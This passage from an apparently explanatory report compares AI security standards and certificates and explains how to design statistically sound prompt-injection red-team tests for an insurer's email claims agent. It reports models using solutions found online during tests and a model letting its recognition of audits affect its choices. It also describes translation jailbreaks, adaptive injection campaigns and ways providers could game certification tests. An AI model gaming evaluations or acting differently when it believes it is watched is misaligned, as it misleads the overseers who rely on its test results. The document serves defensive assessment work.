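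BSI has since started work on a broader framework called A5, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture. *A5* (2026), by the German security consultancy usd, reports that BSI published a draft in July 2026, in German only, and accepted comments until 31 August. The first criteria form a general module that applies regardless of the technology or its use. The audit method follows C5 and the international assurance standard ISAE 3000, so the result should be an auditor's report that customers can read, as with AIC4. The draft criteria may change after the consultation, so a buyer should not accept an audit against them as equivalent to one against the final version.

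### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these security measures legal duties, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. A system's classification depends mainly on its use, not on the platform it runs on. Software that filters job applications is high-risk, as is software that prices life or health insurance for individuals. An assistant that only handles car repair claims probably is not.

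Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph says that high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must deal with:

- poisoned training data
- poisoned components, such as a tampered pre-trained model
- inputs designed to make the model err
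- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

The duty covers prompt injection, although the paragraph does not name it, because someone who hides an instruction in a job application is trying to alter the system's output by exploiting a weakness. However, "where appropriate" leaves the choice of measures open. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the company that supplies the system also assesses it, so a claim of compliance may not involve an independent assessor.

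Under Article 42 of the EU AI Act, a company can use a certificate as evidence that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Authorities must presume that the system meets them if it has a certificate under a scheme created through the EU's Cybersecurity Act and the EU has published a reference to that scheme in its Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate covers, so a certificate for encryption and access control would not be evidence of protection against poisoning.

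General certificates such as ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and C5 do not come from such a scheme, so they do not create the presumption. An AIC4 report does not create it either. KPMG presents AIC4 as a way to show security in line with the Act. A report may well contain useful evidence, but the company would still have to show how it meets each part of Article 15.

A company can also gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and cited in the Official Journal. EN 304 223 is a European standard but does not have this status. The catalogue entry from EVS, the Estonian standards body, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU law connected with the standard.

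The standard intended for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC, Europe's other two standards organisations, released it for formal comment in May 2026 under the title *Artificial intelligence*. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but publication may be late because the draft reached the comment stage more than eight months behind schedule. The presumption of conformity would begin only after the EU cited the standard.

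The draft goes further than EN 304 223 on testing. It has separate sections on testing resistance to poisoning, hostile inputs and attacks on confidentiality, and one on acceptance criteria. If the final criteria are specific, they could set how often an attack may succeed before a system fails the test, which ETSI leaves open. But a provider may use alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies them in its technical documentation.

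The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its section on threats to generative AI is at most about a page long, while data poisoning has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and limiting attacks. Companies that use language models should check whether the generative AI section is longer in the final version.

They have more time to prepare than the original Act allowed. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Older guides can mislead buyers. For example, KPMG's page on AIC4 still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the whole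 Act applies. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote its guide to conformity assessment before the EU approved the amendment.

### Grading the documents

The grades below describe what each document requires, regardless of who has to do the work. A recommendation worded with "should" is graded "mentioned", because a provider can ignore it and still comply. Extraction means attacks through a model's answers, so a rule on encrypting stored weights does not count as covering it.

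The AIC4 grades are based on BSI's public guidance, which names data-extraction attacks but not poisoning or prompt injection. A buyer who has the full catalogue should search it for both and replace "not seen" with the result. The prEN 18282 grades are minimums because the final text may turn its planned measures and tests into requirements.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Poisoning | Extraction | Prompt injection |
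|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Required | Required | Required, through the definition of an adversarial attack |
| ETSI TS 104 033, for platforms | Published | Not seen | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| NIST's predictive-AI overlay | Outline | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
| AIC4 | Published, no longer updated | Not seen | Required for recovery of training data | Not seen |
| A5 | Draft | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
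| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but duties postponed | Required for high-risk systems | Required for high-risk systems | Required for high-risk systems, through the general duty |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | At least mentioned | At least mentioned | At least mentioned |

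## Choosing among certificates made for AI

Most public AI security requirements don't lead to a certificate yet, but a platform can get one under four schemes made for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI. STAR for AI, run by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, covers a long list of security controls. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, and HITRUST, a certification body with many customers in health care, offers an AI add-on to its security assessments. The schemes differ most in whether anyone tests the system by attacking it.

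| Scheme | What someone examines | Who examines it | Attacks on the system | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's process for managing AI | A certification body | None required of the auditor | A certificate with its scope |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The company's answers to a questionnaire | The company, with an optional check by software | None | A listing in a public registry |
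| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Controls from the AI Controls Matrix | A certification body, or an accountant for SOC 2 | The provider's own tests, which the auditor reviews | A listing in the same registry |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and the controls around it | AIUC tests the agent, and an audit firm reviews the controls | Yes, every quarter | A trustmark, and a report to request |
| HITRUST | Up to 44 AI requirements, plus a general security assessment | An outside assessor | Security evaluations, such as trial attacks | A report the provider can share |

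### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001. Its clauses 4 to 10 describe the management system, and an annex lists 38 controls under nine themes (Colby, 2026, *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*). As with ISO/IEC 27001, the auditor examines how the organization manages risks, in this case those of AI.

A company can pass an audit against a management standard even if its model fails an attack test. Suppose a company that sells email agents lists prompt injection as a risk, puts a manager in charge of it and plans a test every quarter. In the first test, 30% of the hostile emails succeed. The manager reports this, and the company's leaders decide to keep selling the agent with a warning while engineers improve it. The auditor sees that the company found a risk, measured it and made a decision, as the standard requires.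 The auditor would be more likely to object if the company had skipped the planned test, even if the agent would have done well in it.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what to manage but not how to prove that safeguards work. LRQA, which certifies companies against management standards, calls this an "evidence gap". The description is fair, although LRQA has an interest in pointing out the gap because it promotes penetration testing as the way to fill it.

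The certificate is still useful, because a company that runs such a process should have records of it. The buyer can ask for the risk assessment's entry on prompt injection, the latest test result and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk.

### The AI Controls Matrix

STAR for AI is based on the AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for cloud-based AI. The version in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 in the mid-2026 version, still in 18 domains. Much of the list is ordinary cloud security, because it includes everything in the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix. One domain, with 13 controls, covers model security.

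The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives the text of the controls and tells auditors what to look for. These are the most relevant ones for the three threats:

| Threat | Control | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | DSP-21 | Measures to "prevent data poisoning in AI models and continuously detect such" |
| Poisoning | DSP-23 | "Regularly validate the consistency and conformity of training, fine-tuning or augmentation data" |
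| Extraction | MDS-06 | Measures to "assess adversarial threats specific to each AI model" |
| Extraction | MDS-07 | Measures to harden the model against the attacks that this analysis identifies |
| Prompt injection | AIS-09 | "Validate, filter, modify or block, as necessary, input against adversarial patterns" |
| Prompt injection | AIS-15 | Ways for the model to "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions" |

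The Matrix deserves a grade of "required" for poisoning because DSP-21 names the threat and creates a duty. But no provider can promise to prevent all poisoning, so in practice an auditor checks for measures such as vetting data sources and looking for anomalies. The experiments with 250 poisoned documents suggest that an attack could get past both.

AIS-15 has a similar problem. The guidelines accept special tokens and role labels as ways to separate instructions from data. These markers make attacks harder but don't prevent them. A provider can therefore satisfy the control and still have a vulnerable model, so "Required" is the right grade for AIS-15 too.

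MDS-06 and MDS-07 do not mention extraction. Under the guidelines, auditors should check that the provider's threat analysis considers it, but they may use professional judgement. If the analysis omits extraction and the auditor accepts the omission, the provider has no duty under MDS-07 to defend against it. A buyer who cares about copying should ask for the analysis before grading this threat higher than "mentioned".

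None of the three threats reaches "tested". Under the guidelines, auditors confirm that the provider carries out red teaming (trial attacks by people playing the attacker) and acts on the findings. The provider can choose the attacks, so the buyer should ask which ones it tried and how many succeeded.

The requirements for protecting against tampered models are more specific. MDS-09 requires the provider to verify a model's signature whenever someone loads the model from storage. MDS-08 requires the provider to compare hashes, but possibly only once a year, so a provider that relied on MDS-08 alone could run a swapped file for months. The guidelines are uneven. For example, the entry on safe file formats in the edition for model providers describes the duties of a different kind of company.

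### Comparing the Matrix with other schemes

Bregkou counts how many of the 247 controls other schemes cover. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 (59%) and misses only five. AIUC-1 fully covers 70 (28%), partly covers 73 and misses 104. These counts are a poor guide to which certificate gives more information about attacks, even though they seem to favour ISO/IEC 42001.

Of the 104 controls that AIUC-1 does not cover, 97 concern areas such as buildings, staff and business continuity, which AIUC-1 leaves by design to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. Without those 97, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of 150 controls (47%), partly covers 73 (49%) and does not cover seven (5%). ISO/IEC 42001 probably scores well because its requirements are general. One broad requirement to manage risk can match many specific controls, although an auditor may never check each of them.

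AIS-15 is one of the seven controls that AIUC-1 lacks. Its absence matters less than it seems, because AIUC-1 tests whether prompt injection works and lets the company choose how to prevent it.

### The levels of STAR for AI

For Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about the Matrix (320 questions in version 1.1), with no outside audit. It can also have software validate its answers and earn a "Valid-AI-ted" badge. The software can catch a vague or incomplete answer, but it cannot test whether an answer is true, for example by trying to download the model weights. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* calls this "Level 1 certification", but ISO/IEC's definition of certification requires a third party. A buyer should treat Level 1 as the provider's own statement.

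Level 2 involves an independent assessment, which a company can get in several ways. A company with a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security in general, can add the Matrix to that audit without obtaining ISO/IEC 42001. A company can also start from ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI, or have an accountant cover the Matrix in a SOC 2 engagement. For judging resistance to attack, the Matrix controls the auditor examined and what they found matter more than the route.

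The date of a Level 2 listing also matters because the requirements have changed. The first version, described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire scored by software. A company could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them and set a date for fixing them. No auditor had to examine the Matrix controls, so a buyer who finds an early listing should ask whether one has assessed them since. Colby still wrote in August 2026 that Level 2 requires ISO/IEC 42001, but the Alliance's current page contradicts this.

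The Alliance is also developing an annex to the Matrix on catastrophic risks. It plans to publish the first registry entries in the second half of 2027, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), so a provider that advertises one now is doing so before any are due to be published.

### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

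The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. *What is AIUC-1*, by ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, lists 51 requirements in six areas. The controls depend on what the agent can do, so two certified agents may have met different ones.

The security requirements include a programme of trial attacks, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists prompt injection among the attacks the programme must cover. The control text published by LatticeFlow AI requires qualified third parties to conduct the testing. According to Schellman, the first audit firm to take part, AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects evidence and writes the report. Schellman says certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents, but the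 buyer also needs to know how many attacks succeeded.

AIUC tests the whole agent because the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, argues that testing only the underlying model cannot show whether a particular deployment is under control, for example whether an agent might issue an unauthorised refund. Control D003 covers which tools the agent may call, transaction limits and records of each call, with human approval optional. In test D004.1, an assessor tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions or read restricted data. The results are close to what the insurer needs to know about its claims assistant.

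AIUC-1 is weak on independence. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The company being assessed also chooses its audit firm and which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies being paid by the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

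AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This is somewhat persuasive, since the sellers of website seals that Edelman studied had no such stake. But AIUC loses money only if it insured the agent and the policy covers what went wrong, so this incentive gives little protection to a buyer whose vendor has no such policy.

*Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, companies in the registry that hold AIUC-1 have been able to add its trustmark to their listings. The Cloud Security Alliance was a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so the trustmark is not an independent endorsement. A single listing could also combine a self-assessment of a whole service with a certificate based on testing for one of its agents.

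### HITRUST's AI certification

A company can get the AI certification only together with one of HITRUST's general security assessments, known as e1, i1 and r2. HITRUST considers 13 threats, including poisoning, extraction and prompt injection. Its requirements include cleaning datasets, limiting how fast customers can query a model, filtering inputs and giving generative models as few permissions as possible. Another requirement covers security evaluations "such as AI red teaming". The number of requirements depends on how the assessment is tailored, so a buyer should check that it included the relevant ones.

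Platform providers and companies that build AI into their products can apply, even if they did not train the model. A company that only uses someone else's AI cannot apply. HITRUST gives the example of a job site whose staff paste CVs into a chatbot by hand. The site uses AI in its process but has no AI system of its own to certify.

Certified companies can also inherit controls, which means relying on a supplier's assessment for part of their own. HITRUST says health companies may be able to inherit 85% of the requirements in a general assessment from a certified cloud provider. This avoids repeated work, but a buyer should ask which AI requirements the assessor examined directly and which the company inherited.

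HITRUST supports its approach by citing the breach record of organisations it has certified. That record has the same selection problem as the Cyber Essentials figures. It also concerns HITRUST's existing certificates, so it is weak evidence about resistance to prompt injection.

### Grades for the three threats

| Scheme | Poisoning | Extraction | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
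| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Required | Mentioned, or required if the provider's threat analysis includes it | Required |
| AIUC-1 | Not seen | At least mentioned | Tested |
| HITRUST | Required, if the tailored assessment includes it | Required, if the tailored assessment includes it | Required, if the tailored assessment includes it |

AIUC-1 gets "at least mentioned" for extraction because it names endpoint scraping, the mass collection of a model's answers, as a risk.

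### Whether the assessor understands AI

An auditor used to checking passwords and backups may not know what to ask about a training dataset. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. According to the British Standards Institution's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), certifying AI management is a new market, so the standard includes specific criteria for auditors' competence.

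*New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, lists the skills needed for certification: technical knowledge of AI, auditing, ethics, law and regulation, and knowledge of the client's industry. The standard also covers how to choose the audit team and calculate how long the audit should take, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). A buyer can compare the actual audit time with these rules, which could help expose the kind of rushed work that has damaged confidence in SOC 2.

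ISO/IEC 42006 came out about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest ISO/IEC 42001 certificates predate its rules for certifiers. A buyer can ask whether an accreditation body has since assessed the certifier against those rules. For example, the British Standards Institution's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that American, Dutch and British bodies have accredited the institution for ISO/IEC 42001.

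The Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (March 2026) supplements ISO/IEC 42006 and its counterpart for ISO/IEC 27001 with requirements for assessing the Matrix. If a certificate follows the ISO/IEC 27001 route, a buyer should ask about the auditors' AI experience, because the underlying audit covers information security in general. The Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (March 2026) introduces a scale for scoring how well a company manages its controls. A high score for model security would be a good sign, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed.

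A qualified management auditor may not be able to carry out a prompt injection attack. A buyer who wants evidence from test attacks should ask who performed them and what experience those people had.

### A platform that hosts customers' own models

Suppose the drug company wants to store and run its fine-tuned model on a hosting platform. The company worries that someone could steal the weights, replace the model file or reach its data from another customer's account. The platform does not choose the training data, and the model only answers questions.

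STAR for AI Level 2 by the ISO/IEC 27001 route is the best fit. Large hosts usually have ISO/IEC 27001 already, and the Matrix adds controls on scanning model files, checking signatures and using safe file formats. The drug company should ask for the auditor's findings on these controls. It should also ask whether anyone tried to load an altered model or reach one customer's fine-tuning job from another's account.

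The Matrix divides responsibility among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and customer. When the drug company fine-tunes the model, it takes on some of the model provider's duties, including protection against poisoning in its own research data, and the host's certificate cannot cover that work.

HITRUST is a reasonable alternative if the host already has one of its assessments, especially if many customers work in health care. ISO/IEC 42001 would add less, because the host does not decide what the models are for. AIUC-1 is a poor fit, because the host has no agent to test and the standard leaves most infrastructure controls to other schemes.

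### A platform that sells agents for email

The insurer is considering a ready-made agent that reads claims emails and can approve payments. Its main worries are indirect prompt injection and misuse of the payment tool. AIUC-1 is the best starting point because it is the only one of the four schemes in which the certifier regularly attacks the agent. The vendor also needs ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 for the infrastructure.

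The insurer should first check that the certificate covers the right agent. According to Schellman, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest one, so a vendor could hold AIUC-1 for a sales chatbot but not for its email agent. The report should list the model version, tools, permissions and data sources. The insurer should then ask for the attack success rate in the latest quarterly test, and whether the test included any attempts to trigger a payment.

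Because AIUC has a financial interest in the scheme, the insurer should also want a test by a firm that neither issues the certificate nor sells the insurance. STAR for AI Level 2 would add useful evidence, since the Matrix requires security boundaries for agents and isolation for their tools. The vendor would be an application provider in the Matrix, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* calls for independent assessments with adversarial testing "where applicable". Adversarial testing clearly applies to an agent that reads strangers' emails, so the insurer should ask why if the assessor left it out.

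If the vendor has only ISO/IEC 42001 certification or a Level 1 listing, the insurer has no independent evidence of how the agent responds to a hostile email. The insurer could make the purchase conditional on an outside test of the agent with the insurer's own payment limits in place.

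## Testing a model so that the result can support a certificate

To support a certificate, an assessor has to set the terms of the test in advance and make enough attempts to justify the reported attack success rate. If an assessor sent ten hostile emails to the insurer's claims assistant and all of them failed, the assessor could truthfully report a rate of zero, but the insurer would learn very little from it. Even if one such email in 50 succeeds, there is an 82% chance that ten in a row will fail.

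Experts see a need for a standard way of doing this. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, report that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming second among AI security projects for cost-effectiveness. (Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells red teaming, as the paper discloses.)

### What to fix before the test

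Suppose the insurer wants to know whether hostile emails can make its assistant pay out money. A plan for the test might look like this.

| Item | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and its settings, not a name that the provider can later point at a newer model |
| System instructions | Version 12 of the insurer's instructions, with the same filters as in daily use |
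| Connected tools | The claims database, the mailbox and a copy of the payment tool that moves no money |
| Attacker knowledge | Which tools the assistant has and how claims work, but not the assistant's instructions |
| Number of attempts | 300 different emails, each sent once, then ten separate campaigns of up to 200 emails |
| Definition of success | The payment tool records a payment that the insurer's rules forbid |
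| Pass mark | No successes among the 300 emails, and at most one successful campaign |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing. It gives the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A provider makes the same mistake if it compares its own rate after one attempt with a competitor's rate after 100.

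How much attackers know can greatly change a test's result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers saw the whole conversation before writing their hostile text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so a model that does well under these conditions has passed a stricter test than one whose attackers had to guess.

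The definition of success can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates forbidden requests into less common languages. The attack scored 96.0% when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when another language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 answers they reviewed, 31 merely translated the request back into English. The insurer can avoid most of this problem by checking whether its payment tool recorded a forbidden payment. If it also tests for leaked information, it may need a person or a model to judge the answers, and the assessor should check a sample of those judgements.

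The plan also has to state what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculated their success rate from attempts, and a reader who mistook it for the rate per submission would underestimate that rate by a factor of four.

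### How many attempts are enough

If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no successes in 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, 1%. The bound means that if the true rate were above 1%, a test like this would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no successes. It does not mean that the true rate is zero or close to 1%.

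The number of attempts needed to rule out a rate grows quickly as the rate falls. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an assessor needs 299 attempts without a success to rule out a rate of 1% at this standard, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Ruling out 1% takes 473 attempts if the pass mark allows one success and 628 if it allows two. Allowing a few successes requires more attempts but makes a good model less likely to fail. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, for example, has a 26% chance of failing a 300-attempt test that allows no successes.

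The calculation used earlier for GPT-6 Sol gives a high risk even at 1% per attempt. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A bound of 1% per email is therefore too weak for an insurer that expects 100 hostile emails. To show that the chance of any success in 100 emails is below 5%, the assessor would have to rule out success rates of about 0.05% per email or higher, which takes more than 5,800 attempts without a success.

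Repeating an identical request can be enough to get a harmful answer from a model that refused it the first time. In a baseline test by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2, an old open model, gave no harmful answers to 50 forbidden requests. When they sent each request 100 times, the language model used as a judge flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since judging 100 answers per request makes a false alarm more likely, but a single refusal is clearly weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

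### Why real attempts are not independent

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and the formulas ignore this variation. Suppose that half of all assistants resist an attack completely and the other half give way on 2% of attempts. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant is 43%, rather than the 63% the formulas give. If the insurer has one of the vulnerable assistants, the chance is 87%.

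Newer results also show that the chance of a successful attack varies between scenarios. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent, using an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If all attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about 27 scenarios, but it broke 13. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this variation by describing the unknown chance of success with a range of possible values (a beta distribution) instead of a single rate. An assessor who uses this approach needs results from many scenarios to estimate that range.

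Attempts can also resemble one another. If an assessor writes 30 emails and makes ten versions of each, a model that resists one version will probably resist the other nine. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends reporting, gives the effective number of attempts:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of versions in a group, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 300 emails provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. This calculation is approximate. If no attempt succeeds, the assessor cannot estimate ρ from the test and has to use a cautious value from earlier tests.

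Finally, attackers learn from their failures. If a tester sends 200 emails, rewriting each one after seeing the response to the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial because the emails depend on one another. To get a second trial, someone else has to start again without the first tester's notes. If ten separate campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 26%.

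Failed campaigns can be strong evidence that a system is secure if the testers are good. Kaur gives the example of a team that breaks into 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign by this team divides the odds that the system is vulnerable by nine. If the team also breaks into 85% of safe systems, a failure reduces the odds by only a third. An assessor should therefore run the same kind of campaign against a system with a known weakness, because the testers' failure against the insurer's assistant means little if they cannot break into that system either.

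### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks that somebody wrote before the test, usually for other models. The upper bound covers only attacks like those in the set, so even a correct bound may be a poor guide to how well the insurer's assistant would withstand an attacker who studies it. Research on adaptive attacks generally finds that models are much less resistant to new attacks written for them than to known ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the best attack's success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

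A fixed set of test attacks also becomes less useful over time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a set drawn from about 1.8 million attack attempts. The attacks achieved nearly every goal in the set against most models within ten queries. In 2026 Anthropic stopped reporting results on this set because several of its model releases had scored at or near the best possible result, so the set no longer distinguished between them.

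Testing two versions of a model on the same fixed set of attacks is still the easiest way to compare them. For a certificate, the assessor should add new attacks and limit the time or number of emails each attacker can use. The limit keeps the test comparable with later ones even though the attacks differ.

### Automated tests, red teams and competitions

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | What it can miss |
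|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Low per attempt, once someone has built the software | High, if the assessor keeps the attacks, settings and software version | Ideas outside the software's search |
| Expert red team | High, mostly for skilled people's time | Low, because another team may try different attacks | Rare failures, because the team makes few attempts |
| Public competition | Prizes and running costs, spread over many attempts | Low, because the participants and their effort change | Weaknesses in a buyer's own private set-up |

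*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual attacks by 1,674 users of a public training site, who made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attacked with some automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. Automation did best where the attacker had to search systematically, though people working by hand were sometimes faster at challenges that needed a creative idea.

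People who write attack software may be more skilled or more patient, so the difference does not prove that automation itself is better. The researchers also had to infer who used automation, partly by asking language models to examine the records. Persistence did matter, since only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried.

Manual and automated testing work well together. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's testers found their first successful attacks by hand, then used automation to generate many more. An assessor could do the same by giving a red team's best ideas to software that tries variations of them.

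Competitions are cheap for the number of attacks they produce. Dziemian and colleagues' competition had 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes, which is about 15 cents per attempt, excluding the cost of running it. Participants broke all 13 models. But a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Of the five families of attack that worked most widely, four were each contributed by a single participant, so the competition might have missed them if those people had not taken part.

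For the insurer, automated tests are the best way to make the 300 attempts, and at least two independent teams should run the campaigns. A competition makes more sense for the model's developer, because few insurers would want hundreds of strangers attacking a copy of their claims system.

### Writing the result on a certificate

Many published results leave out what a buyer needs to interpret them. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an old model, reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The testers had collected five answers to each prompt, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

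If the insurer's assistant passed the test in the plan, a useful entry on the certificate could read as follows (the results are invented):

> From 2 to 13 November 2026, the assessor attacked the claims assistant in the configuration listed in Annex A. The attackers knew its tools but not its instructions. They sent 300 single emails, each using a different idea, and none caused a forbidden payment. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1.0% of such emails, assuming independence. The assessor also ran 10 adaptive campaigns, each with a new tester and up to 200 emails, and one caused a forbidden payment. The 95% upper bound is 39% of such campaigns. To test the payment limit, the assessor sent 50 payment commands above $200 directly to the tool, which refused all of them. The assistant handled 194 of 200 honest claims correctly. The assessor ran no other tests of this configuration.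 The result does not cover other models, instructions or tools, or the leaking of customers' files.

The insurer can see from this that single emails rarely work but a determined attacker might well succeed, so it should keep the payment limit. A certificate with only the words "passed prompt injection testing" would have left out the successful campaign.

A certificate should list results for each kind of harm separately. CAISI tested five hostile tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and found an average success rate of 57%. The tasks differed widely in their success rates and in the damage they could cause. If the insurer's certificate combined the success rates for forbidden payments and harmless emails into one average, the insurer could not use it to estimate its losses.

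### How a provider could pass without becoming safer

If a provider knows the test emails, it can train the model to refuse them or write a filter that recognises them. The model may also find the answers itself. CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved one of 40 hacking exercises by using a solution it found online. The assessor should keep the emails private and write new ones for each test.

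A provider could also pick easy attacks. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Almost any strong model would therefore get a perfect score on a set of attacks drawn only from those that had worked on weak models. The assessor should choose the attacks and include some that have worked on well-defended models.

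Repeating the test until the model passes is harder to detect. A model with a true attack success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a successful attack. If the provider can take the test ten times and publish only the best result, that chance rises to about 40%. The provider should have to register each test before it starts, and the certificate should list the failed tests.

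Retesting after a repair can mislead in the same way. Even if the provider has changed nothing, an attack that normally succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of failing in a single retest, but only about a 3% chance of failing in five retests in a row.

The plan's pass mark needs to include a minimum share of honest claims that the assistant must handle correctly, because an assistant that refuses every claim would pass a test that counts only forbidden payments. The assessor should also compare the filters and settings used in the test with those on the live system, in case the provider made them stricter for the test.

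The model may behave differently if it recognises a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The audits covered the model's general behaviour, not prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. The insurer's assessor can reduce the problem by mixing the hostile emails with copies of ordinary claims, in the same format and at the usual rate, so that the test looks as much as possible like a normal working day.

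## Finding out what happens to a certificate when the software changes

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, but the provider can replace the model a week later. Under most schemes the certificate stays valid. The scheme's rules on renewal and change determine whether anyone has to tell the buyer about the new model or test it.

### How long each certificate lasts

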